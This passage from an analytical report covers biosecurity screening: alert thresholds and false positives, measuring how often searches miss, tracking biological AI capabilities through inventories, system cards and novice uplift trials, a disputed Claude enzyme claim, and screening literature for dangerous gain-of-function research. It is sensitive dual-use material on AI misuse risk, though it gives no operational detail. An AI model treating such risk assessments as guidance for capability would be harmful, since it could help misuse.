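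GAO traced the process more closely at 11 banks in a 2020 review. One community bank had about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and reported nine, or about 0.1% of the alerts. On average, the banks spent about 83% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on monitoring and investigating alerts, and about 7% on writing and filing the reports. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) repeats an estimate that 95% of automatic alerts are false positives while most suspicious activity escapes detection.

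These numbers only approximate precision. A bank may dismiss an alert about a real criminal, and busy police may ignore a good report. As of 2024, GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track the outcomes of US efforts against illicit finance.

The reports were still useful despite their low precision. In GAO's survey of staff at six federal agencies, an estimated 72% of those who conducted investigations had used bank reports in that work. Many were looking for more information about somebody they already suspected, which is much easier than finding an unknown criminal among millions of customers. A database of weak leads on laboratories could be useful in the same way, as long as nobody treats a laboratory's presence in it as evidence.

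Biological searches will often be harder than banks' searches for money laundering. Banks hold full records of their own customers' transactions and can ask customers for documents. Money laundering is also much more common than secret weapons work.

### Setting a threshold

Most screening programs score each item and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more innocent ones. The National Research Council illustrated this tradeoff with 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it expected any real polygraph to be. A low threshold flagged eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, while a high one flagged two spies and 39 loyal employees.

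The high threshold classified more than 99.5% of employees correctly but missed eight of the ten spies, so overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a search for something rare. Moving to the low threshold would catch six more spies but add 1,559 false accusations, or about 260 for each extra spy. This marginal figure is the one to use when deciding whether to lower a threshold.

Whether 260 is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let p be the probability that a lead is true, M the loss from ignoring it if it is true, and F the loss from pursuing it if it is false. Pursuing the lead is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, when the odds that it is true, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed F ÷ M. M should include only the harm that pursuing the lead could have prevented.

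A flagged paper from the first example has odds of about 1 to 105 of meriting review. It is worth reading if missing a paper that merits review would be worse than wasting 105 half-hours, and many analysts would agree that it would be. If analysts think that falsely accusing a laboratory is nine times as bad as staying silent about a guilty one, they need to be at least 90% sure before they publicly name a laboratory. One search can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for reading a document and much higher ones for contacting an employer or publishing a name.

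Nobody can measure these harms precisely. The National Research Council saw no scientific basis for putting some of them on a single scale, and thought that elected officials or people they appoint should make the trade-off. But to use the formula, people must state the ratio they are assuming. A false alarm can do severe harm even without a formal accusation. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers affected were in effect suspended for years. False reassurance is also a danger. The council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing a polygraph cleared an employee of suspicion, although a pass added very little information.

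Ranking leads often works better than a yes-or-no alarm. A team that can check 500 papers a year can start with the 500 highest scores, whereas it would have no way to prioritize 20,188 identical flags. It can also stop when the leads are no longer useful. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), which tests ways to find money-laundering accounts, reports that for most laundering patterns, around 70% of the alerts from its better models were true cases. Among the ten accounts that these models ranked highest, more than nine were true cases. The data were synthetic, so a real bank might see worse results.

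The scores have to be fine enough to rank by. Two older methods in the same comparison gave so many accounts equal scores that their "top ten" contained more than ten accounts. Analysts also need to remember that a rank is only relative. Even if none of 10,000 laboratories is illicit, one will still come first.

### Estimating how much a search misses

Analysts learn about false alarms by checking flags, but they learn much less about misses, because a missed case looks like the harmless items they never examined. None of BioWatch's 149 alarms involved an attack, so they showed something about its false positives but not its sensitivity. The government could not release live agents over a city to measure this. GAO concluded that officials could not say, with any defined level of statistical certainty, that the system would reliably detect its intended target, an attack large enough to cause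 10,000 casualties. The quiet years after 2012 likewise cannot show whether the stricter cut-off made the system more likely to miss an attack.

Analysts could estimate sensitivity by taking published papers that experts have already judged to merit review, mixing their records into the year's papers and counting how many of them the program flags. This test will overstate sensitivity if the planted papers are more obvious than the ones analysts are worried about, or if a language model flags a famous case because its training data included it.

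Planted items can also test the human reviewers, who tend to miss things they rarely see. In a laboratory task resembling airport baggage screening, people's error rate was 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when fewer than 1% did. A reviewer who does well on a training set full of true cases may do much worse on real leads.

Suppose the program flags all 20 planted papers. Its measured miss rate is zero, but that could be luck. If the program really missed 14% of such papers, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰). The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 14%. For larger tests without a miss, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of items, which gives about 5% for 60 items and 1% for 300. The bound applies only to cases that resemble the test items.

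Historical cases are more realistic, but there are very few confirmed illicit programmes. If a method finds one of two, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99%. Known programmes may also have been easier to find than the ones that remain hidden. Analysts who chose their indicators by studying the Soviet programme can't use it as a fair test of those indicators.

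Analysts can also examine a random sample of the items that the program did not flag, but this works badly when true cases are very rare. In the literature example, about 1,980,000 papers are unflagged and ten of them merit review. If analysts read 1,000 of these papers at random and find nothing, the upper bound on the share that merit review is 0.3%, or nearly 6,000 missed papers.

They would learn more from papers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, although this sample would not represent the rest of the unflagged papers. They could also compare the results with a separate source, such as a list of papers that specialists independently decide merit review. If the program flagged 30 of the 40 papers on that list, its sensitivity is around 75%, at least for the kind of paper that specialists notice.

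### What better AI can change

Better AI can make each check faster. If a language model helped reviewers check a flag in 3 minutes instead of 30, the 20,188 flags in the literature example would take about 1,000 hours. Precision would be no higher, but many more organisations would have enough staff time to run the search.

AI can also reduce the error rates. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on screening tools, cites a model tested at Norway's DNB Bank that helped cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. In the Rwandan mobile money study, 64 of the 72 original alerts were true cases, a precision of 89%, even though only one transaction in 1,000 was laundering. High precision is possible at a low base rate if true cases look different enough from harmless ones. But the money-laundering researchers had test data that recorded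 which transactions were criminal, while analysts looking for weapons programmes have only a handful of confirmed examples.

Making flags easier to produce can also give other people more to read. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and the Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* predicts that AI agents will increase the number dramatically. Austrac, Australia's financial intelligence regulator, has already urged several banks to use AI more carefully, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Its deputy chief executive said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports.

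Better software cannot change how rare illicit sites are. If two of 10,000 sites are illicit, a method that finds both would need a specificity of 99.98% for half of its flags to be correct. Software also cannot analyse records that nobody has published, sold or left visible. If one of the two illicit sites has left no public trace, a search of public records cannot have a sensitivity above 50%. If the other has left exactly the same records as an ordinary vaccine plant, the likelihood ratio is 1, and better analysis of those records cannot distinguish the site from the plant.

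## Tracking what AI systems can do in biology

Advances in biological AI are common and developers advertise them, so analysts must work out which announcements describe a real change in what people can do, and how much skill, equipment and money those people would still need. Searching for illicit laboratories is a different problem, because they are rare and their owners hide them, so a search turns up mostly false alarms.

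Analysts track these capabilities in five steps. They list the existing systems, read the papers and technical documents about them, compare test results over time, check whether anyone has confirmed the results in a laboratory, and find out who can obtain each system. They should also decide beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, because otherwise they will tend to judge results by how much publicity they receive.

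### Listing the systems

One of the two main public inventories of biological AI models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, produced by RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It scores each tool on misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). The researchers assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). They rated another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. One worrying ability among the Red tools is predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

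The 57 tools were chosen for being advanced, so the index doesn't show that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The index also doesn't name the tools. That is sensible, since a ranked list of the most misusable tools would help people who want to misuse them, but outsiders therefore can't check a score or see whether a particular tool has moved up.

The index is also a snapshot. RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools, a specialised language model would screen them, and experts would review the ones that looked most important. The public would see summaries, and trusted government users would see detailed assessments.

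Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has made a much larger inventory with less detail on each entry. For its 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, researchers searched academic databases and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. A language model labeled each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on its title and abstract. The researchers kept the "Maybe" papers because they considered missing a relevant paper worse than screening an extra one. After a second screening of the full texts, another language model extracted details such as each system's purpose, training data and safeguards. The final inventory contains 1,196 models released since September 2024. People reviewed only 72 of them in full, choosing those that were highly cited or otherwise notable.

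The two inventories are not fully independent. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the Global Risk Index, and RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied Epoch AI's first set of search terms. A kind of tool that falls outside those categories could be missing from both inventories.

Listing tools one at a time may also understate what they can do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes language-model agents that can plan, use outside tools and carry out complex workflows. With such agents, someone who can describe a goal in plain English may be able to use a specialised biological model that only a computational biologist could operate last year. An inventory should therefore record which agents can run which tools.

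### Reading papers and system cards

Once a model is on the list, the analyst reads what its developers have published about it. For large language models the main document is usually a system card, in which a company describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. University groups, which build most of the publicly documented biological models, normally publish only a paper.

Few of those papers discuss misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its survey, or about 38. The figure was 95% for frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and 1.4% for all other models. Only 2.5% of the surveyed models had a documented risk assessment.

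The 3.2% figure for models with safeguards is probably a little low. Epoch AI's staff checked every entry that recorded a safeguard, which removes false positives. But for most of the entries that recorded none, they relied on the language model's reading, and developers may have added protections that their papers don't mention. An earlier survey, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, put the share at under 3%. The newer survey covers more kinds of model, and over half of its models with safeguards are frontier language models, so the small difference doesn't indicate progress.

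A recorded safeguard may also be ineffective. Epoch AI counted safeguards but did not test them, and it warns that users who can download and retrain a model may be able to undo some of them.

System cards contain more evidence, but the company that wrote the card also sells the model. The useful details are often in the test conditions: which version the company tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, what tools and how much time people had, and who graded the answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, reports that PhD-level biologists with access to AI models scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for biologists who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The exercise tested only planning, so it can't show how the biologists would have done in a laboratory.

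Some companies also invite outsiders to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, assessed OpenAI models in 2026 and judged their experimental planning comparable to that in ambitious postdoctoral projects. The models consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so its assessment is better evidence of the models' capabilities than of how well the safeguards work.

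### What test scores measure

Knowledge tests consist of questions with agreed answers. They are cheap to repeat, so they are useful for comparing one year's models with the next. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This is strong evidence that o3 could give good written advice, but much weaker evidence about whether a beginner could follow it.

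Computer-based tasks, such as analysing genetic data, writing a program or designing an experiment in a simulated laboratory, come closer to research but are harder to score. As The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* explains, some tests with real data treat one scientist's conclusions as the right answer, though another might have analysed the data differently. A simulator avoids this problem because its designers know the answer. But according to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, it's unclear how closely success in a simulated laboratory tracks success with real data.

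Comparing scores over time only works if the test conditions stay the same. A model that can search the web will probably beat an older one that couldn't, even if the underlying model is no better. Test questions also leak onto the internet, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Some researchers score a refusal as zero, so a newer model with stricter safeguards can appear less capable than its predecessor. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer detect improvement.

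Specialised biological models have had less of this testing than language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that some basic measurements are still missing, including what these models can do and how quickly that is changing.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the company tests it reviewed were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal only a limited amount. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, since the tests did show that the risk was plausible.

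### How much AI helps beginners

A more direct approach is to give some people an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how they do. Researchers call the difference "uplift". Two studies published in February 2026 measured it for novices and got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied work done entirely on computers. They recruited ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without language models on a long series of questions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding and problem-solving tasks, each either with or without language models throughout. Everyone could use the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

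Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without language models to just over 17% with them, a little more than a threefold improvement, but most answers were still wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Novices with language models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. In the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the models made no clear difference.

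Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that novices with AI are generally as good as experts. The language models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with AI scored 0.25. The novices seem not to have gotten all the help the models could give, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stay the same.

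Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They conclude that language models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". The study supports the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because no participant used laboratory equipment.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. The language models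 ran without their usual safety filters, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When all the tasks were pooled, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

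The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a fivefold improvement look unlikely for these models and these novices. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the successful participants did not show that they could have done the work on their own.

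People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, smarter models may not help much more. The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case better models could make a large difference.

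*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined this using the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an early part of this step right. The new analysis checked what people later used in the laboratory and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

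It was still an obstacle, as 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the other participants, so giving everyone a workable plan might not have produced a 41% success rate. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security.

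Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first, because experts already have the skills that novices lack. An analyst who waits for a positive result in a novice trial could therefore miss earlier uplift to experts.

### Checking for laboratory confirmation

A developer's claim that an AI system has designed something biological is stronger if someone has made the design and found that it works, and it also matters who did the testing. In 2026 Anthropic used its Claude models to design proteins that would attach to 15 chosen targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and found ones that worked for 14 of the targets, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. These results are better evidence than a computer prediction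 or a test by Anthropic's own staff. They show that the proteins attach to their targets, which is only one of the things a useful drug has to do.

Researchers at the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, went further by using an AI model to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to Collison in *Arc Discoveries*, they then made the viruses, which killed *E. coli*. Collison helped to found the institute and is not a neutral source, but producing a working virus is a much harder test than producing a plausible-looking sequence. An analyst should record this as a result about viruses that infect bacteria, not viruses that infect people.

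Analysts also need to record what people contributed to laboratory results, even when a laboratory could fairly be called "AI-run". *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) reviewed AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner points out that the system could reduce the expertise its users need, but that the paper describing AutoDNA does not measure this or show that novices could do dangerous work with it.

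### Finding out who can obtain a system

A powerful model that ten employees can use poses a different risk from a weaker one that anybody can download. Developers often announce a model as "open" without making clear what outsiders could do with it. Running a model independently usually requires both its code and its weights, the numerical values learned in training. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models had public code for running them, but only 23% had public weights. About 46% had public training data, which could help a skilled team rebuild a model. Only 3.8% were available solely through a programming interface, which lets the developer control access.

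Cost may not be much of a barrier. Most biological AI models are small by modern standards, and Epoch AI thinks progress in the field depends more on good data than on computing power. Lack of skill may be a bigger barrier, at least until agents make the models easier to use.

Analysts also need to check any restrictions on access to a system. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* summarises a framework for managed access with three elements: risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Analysts can look for each element in a developer's terms and application forms, though a form that accepts any email address does little to restrict access.

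### Deciding in advance what counts as a breakthrough

Almost any of the results above could support a headline about a breakthrough. To avoid being misled, analysts can write down their criteria for a breakthrough before the next announcement. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, frames the problem around capabilities. These are a better basis for criteria than model names, which change every few months.

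The criteria below are illustrative. An advance would count as a breakthrough if it met either of the first two and the analyst could also answer the last two.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| New biological ability | An independent laboratory confirms a function of security concern that earlier systems could not produce | A new sequence, a predicted structure or a resemblance to something known |
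| Help to people | A controlled trial finds at least a fivefold rise in success, and its confidence interval excludes anything below twofold | A higher score on a knowledge test |
| Human contribution | Logs show what people chose, corrected and did by hand | The developer's description of the system as autonomous |
| Access | The analyst knows who can use the system, at what cost and with what checks | The word "open" or "restricted" in an announcement |

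The fivefold figure has some basis. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and forecasters' predictions for the original trial, success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, were well off. Another team could reasonably choose a threefold threshold, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

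Analysts should also have a rule for inconclusive evidence. If a trial is too small to detect a doubling, they should treat the question as open rather than record the result as "no uplift". Smaller advances still deserve attention. For example, a sharp rise in test scores could prompt a closer look at a model without being called a breakthrough.

Criteria will sometimes need to change, and it is sensible to record when and why. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before their trial began. They later adjusted one of the thresholds for success, but did so before learning which participants had used AI, and disclosed the change.

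### A disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt (2026), in the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

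Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected, telling CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

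The announcement makes separate claims about novelty, autonomy and biology, and they don't stand or fall together.

Both sides could be right about novelty. The Copenhagen team had not published, so the system could be new to the scientific literature but already familiar to a few specialists. A search of published papers would not have revealed the overlap. Dated laboratory records and database entries could establish who found what first, but not whether the Copenhagen work had influenced the agents' search. To determine that, outsiders would need the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents and a record of what information the agents could reach.

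The objection also makes part of Anthropic's claim more credible. If specialists had spent four years on the same enzymes, the agents had probably picked out something real and interesting. If the agents had no hint, it would be impressive that they took 21 hours to reach a result a human team had worked on for years, even though the team got there first.

It is less clear how much the agents did alone. The Smithsonian magazine article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) says the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. But researchers prompted the agents, and Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying human scientists did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's announcement describes a way of working in which agents collaborate with people "in every step of the process". The strongest claim of autonomy can therefore apply only to the database search. To assess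 even that claim, an analyst would want to know who chose the kind of enzyme to look for, how many candidates the agents proposed, and who selected this one.

As of early October, nobody had established what the system does. CRISPR became important because it can cut DNA at a chosen place, but a similar arrangement of repeats doesn't show that the new system can do that or anything else useful.

This isn't a breakthrough under the criteria above, because the enzyme system's function is unconfirmed, there is no measurement of how much the AI helps users, and there is no public log of what people contributed. A fair entry would say that AI agents picked out an unusual enzyme system from a very large body of DNA data, that specialists had apparently been studying it already, and that its function and the extent of human guidance were unknown. The entry should change if Anthropic releases the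 logs or an experiment reveals the function.

### What public information leaves out

The most capable systems may not be public. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Tests of released models can only give a lower bound on what such systems could do in biology. Similarly, Epoch AI says it has limited insight into the models that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies develop in-house. It also left out about 165 papers because it could only get them by buying them one by one.

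Even when an outside evaluator gets access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal company data about the pace of AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Biological evaluations also face this difficulty, and there is more reason to keep their details secret because they could help someone cause harm. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement when evidence is withheld, but they can at least check whether the evaluator saw the full evidence, who decided on the redactions, and whether the evaluator says that the published conclusion still reflects what it saw.

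Modified copies of downloadable models are even harder to track. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 models, about one in five, were fine-tuned versions of existing models, meaning that developers had trained them further for a particular purpose. At least 58 of these came from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. The survey counts only copies described in papers, so it misses models that people adapt privately, and the original developer may never know about those either. An analyst assessing a downloadable model should therefore consider what a competent team could turn it into as well as what it does at release.

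Public information also arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The reanalysis of its transcripts followed in November, when the tested models were well out of date. Anthropic's biology laboratory had been operating since the spring of 2026, but the public learned about it only in September. Inventories can hide these delays, because Epoch AI usually uses a paper's publication date as an estimate of the model's release date.

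An analyst can account for publication delays by recording when the work behind each result took place and when the result became public. After a few dozen entries, the analyst can estimate the usual delay. If it is six months, an inventory completed in December mostly describes what developers could do in June.

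## Searching scientific papers for dangerous or unlawful research

Scientific papers are the best public record of which experiments biologists have done, where they did them, and who funded them. Analysts search them for research that could do great harm if it went wrong or were misused, and for research that broke a rule. Most dangerous research is lawful, and a laboratory can break a rule while doing something harmless.

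### Defining the category

Much of the public argument has been about gain-of-function research. In genetics, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, roughly the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In policy debates, it usually means experiments that make a pathogen better at causing disease, for example by making it more transmissible. Loss-of-function research weakens a pathogen, often to make a vaccine.

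"Gain of function" is a poor search term because it has two meanings. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found 20,099 papers with the phrase in the title or abstract in PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. More than 73% concerned human genes and mentioned no microbe. The researchers reviewed the other 5,346 and judged 145 to be about dangerous research, using seven outcomes that US policy has treated as warning signs since 2012. But 59 of the 145 were reviews or policy articles, and 47 described experiments on drug resistance. The researchers counted only 15 papers as dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

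Searching for the phrase also misses many relevant papers. Godbold and colleagues had separately collected 62 papers in which researchers gave one microbe a disease-related ability from another, and they considered most of this work dangerous by the same criteria. Only 12 of the 62 papers (19%) used the phrase.

An analyst should define the category of research they are searching for by what an experiment did, and include examples that fall just inside and just outside it. The definition must also specify whether an experiment counts if the researchers expected a dangerous result and didn't get one.

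### Collecting, sorting and labelling

Besides journal articles, a search can cover preprint servers, which carry papers before peer review; grant databases, which show what researchers planned to do; and theses, which often describe methods at greater length than articles. To build its inventory of biological models, Epoch AI searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv using both keywords and broader concepts. For searches in other languages, specialists who read the field in that language should write the search terms, because literal translations of the English terms may not match the ones scientists use.

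One experiment can appear as a grant, a thesis, a preprint and an article. Analysts should count it once but keep the versions linked, since the differences can be informative. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) describes a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus that had a statement about protecting public health added in a late revision. Someone who read only the final version could give that statement too much weight as evidence of the researchers' motives.

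A program then sorts the records. Keyword filters are easy to run and inspect, but they depend on authors choosing the expected words. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-established filter for randomised trials missed one because the abstract used the abbreviation "RCT" instead of a word like "randomised". A language model can recognise the meaning, but its mistakes are harder to explain. Both methods need text. For *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) assembled 128,299 medical records but had to drop 8,604 that had no abstract. In a search for dangerous research, a person should check the titles of records without abstracts.

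Experts also need to label a sample of the papers the program accepted and rejected, without knowing which are which. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) is a good example. Its three authors labelled 150 abstracts that a language model had classed as biology and 150 it had classed as something else. Pairs of authors initially agreed on 96% of the abstracts, and they found that 16 of the 150 rejected abstracts were about biology.

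Experts agree less often on whether a paper describes dangerous research than on what the paper is about. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether 22 virus papers described dangerous gain-of-function research. All three said yes to nine papers and no to six, and they split on the other seven. The second and third specialists gave their opinions after the first had written an assessment, so independent reviewers might have disagreed more often. The published table also appears to list one paper twice, once with a unanimous vote and once with a split.

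If experts split on a third of the papers, a program's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose labels the analyst uses. It is better to keep "disputed" as a separate label and calculate the error rates twice, counting the disputed papers first as dangerous and then as harmless.

Finally, people read the flagged papers in full, including the methods and supplementary files. They record which part of the definition each paper meets and the most likely innocent explanation. They also have to consider whether each paper is genuine, since some are fabricated. The finished list should stay restricted, for the same reason that the Global Risk Index doesn't name its tools.

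### The 2023 map of gain-of-function research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, carried out most of these steps for *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, August 2023). The team used publication dates, article types and subject tags to narrow PubMed's roughly 37 million records to 159,227 candidates. They read more than 300 papers to settle their definition, then wrote 201 rules of thumb. For instance, a paper containing the word "recombinant" was judged more likely to be relevant, and one containing "human trial" less likely. The team then trained a neural network on the rough labels these rules produced.

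The network picked out about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. CSET's experts then labelled a sample of 200 documents and estimated the network's recall (sensitivity) at 0.80. A second sample of 1,000 gave a precision of 0.58, which implies that only about 4,100 of the 7,000 papers met the study's definition, although the study sometimes describes all of them as meeting it.

CSET's experts agreed closely on the 50 documents that they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their question was easier than the one Godbold's specialists faced, because they had to decide whether an experiment increased or reduced a pathogen's abilities, not whether it was dangerous.

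Many of the relevant papers would not worry a biosecurity analyst. Nearly twice as many studies resulted in loss of function as in gain of function, and 29% involved both. About 24% were directly related to vaccines. Of the 488 papers the experts examined in detail, fewer than 1% used pathogens for which US guidance recommends the highest biosafety level. The map was useful for showing policymakers how much ordinary research a broad rule would affect, but an analyst looking for dangerous work would need a much narrower second search.

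### How accurately language models screen papers

The closest recent test of the biosecurity task is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used keywords to narrow them down to 2,361. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The model scored each preprint three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. If the same share held for all 2,361, they would have about 550 flagged preprints, which a small team could read in a few months.

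Nobody knows how many of those flags are correct, because Sharma and colleagues did not have experts label the preprints on a large scale and so could not calculate sensitivity or specificity. GPT-4.1 did give far higher scores to the keyword-selected preprints than to 500 biology preprints without the keywords or 500 preprints drawn mostly from other sciences, but that was an easy test. Harmless papers full of alarming keywords are harder to classify. For example, one flagged study of how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people had a legitimate public health purpose.

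The scores were not very stable either. Across GPT-4.1's three runs, Krippendorff's alpha ranged by criterion from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the minimum usually recommended for reliable conclusions. Scores also depended heavily on the model. The keyword-selected preprints averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, a model that users can download, so a threshold of 3 sets a quite different standard for each model.

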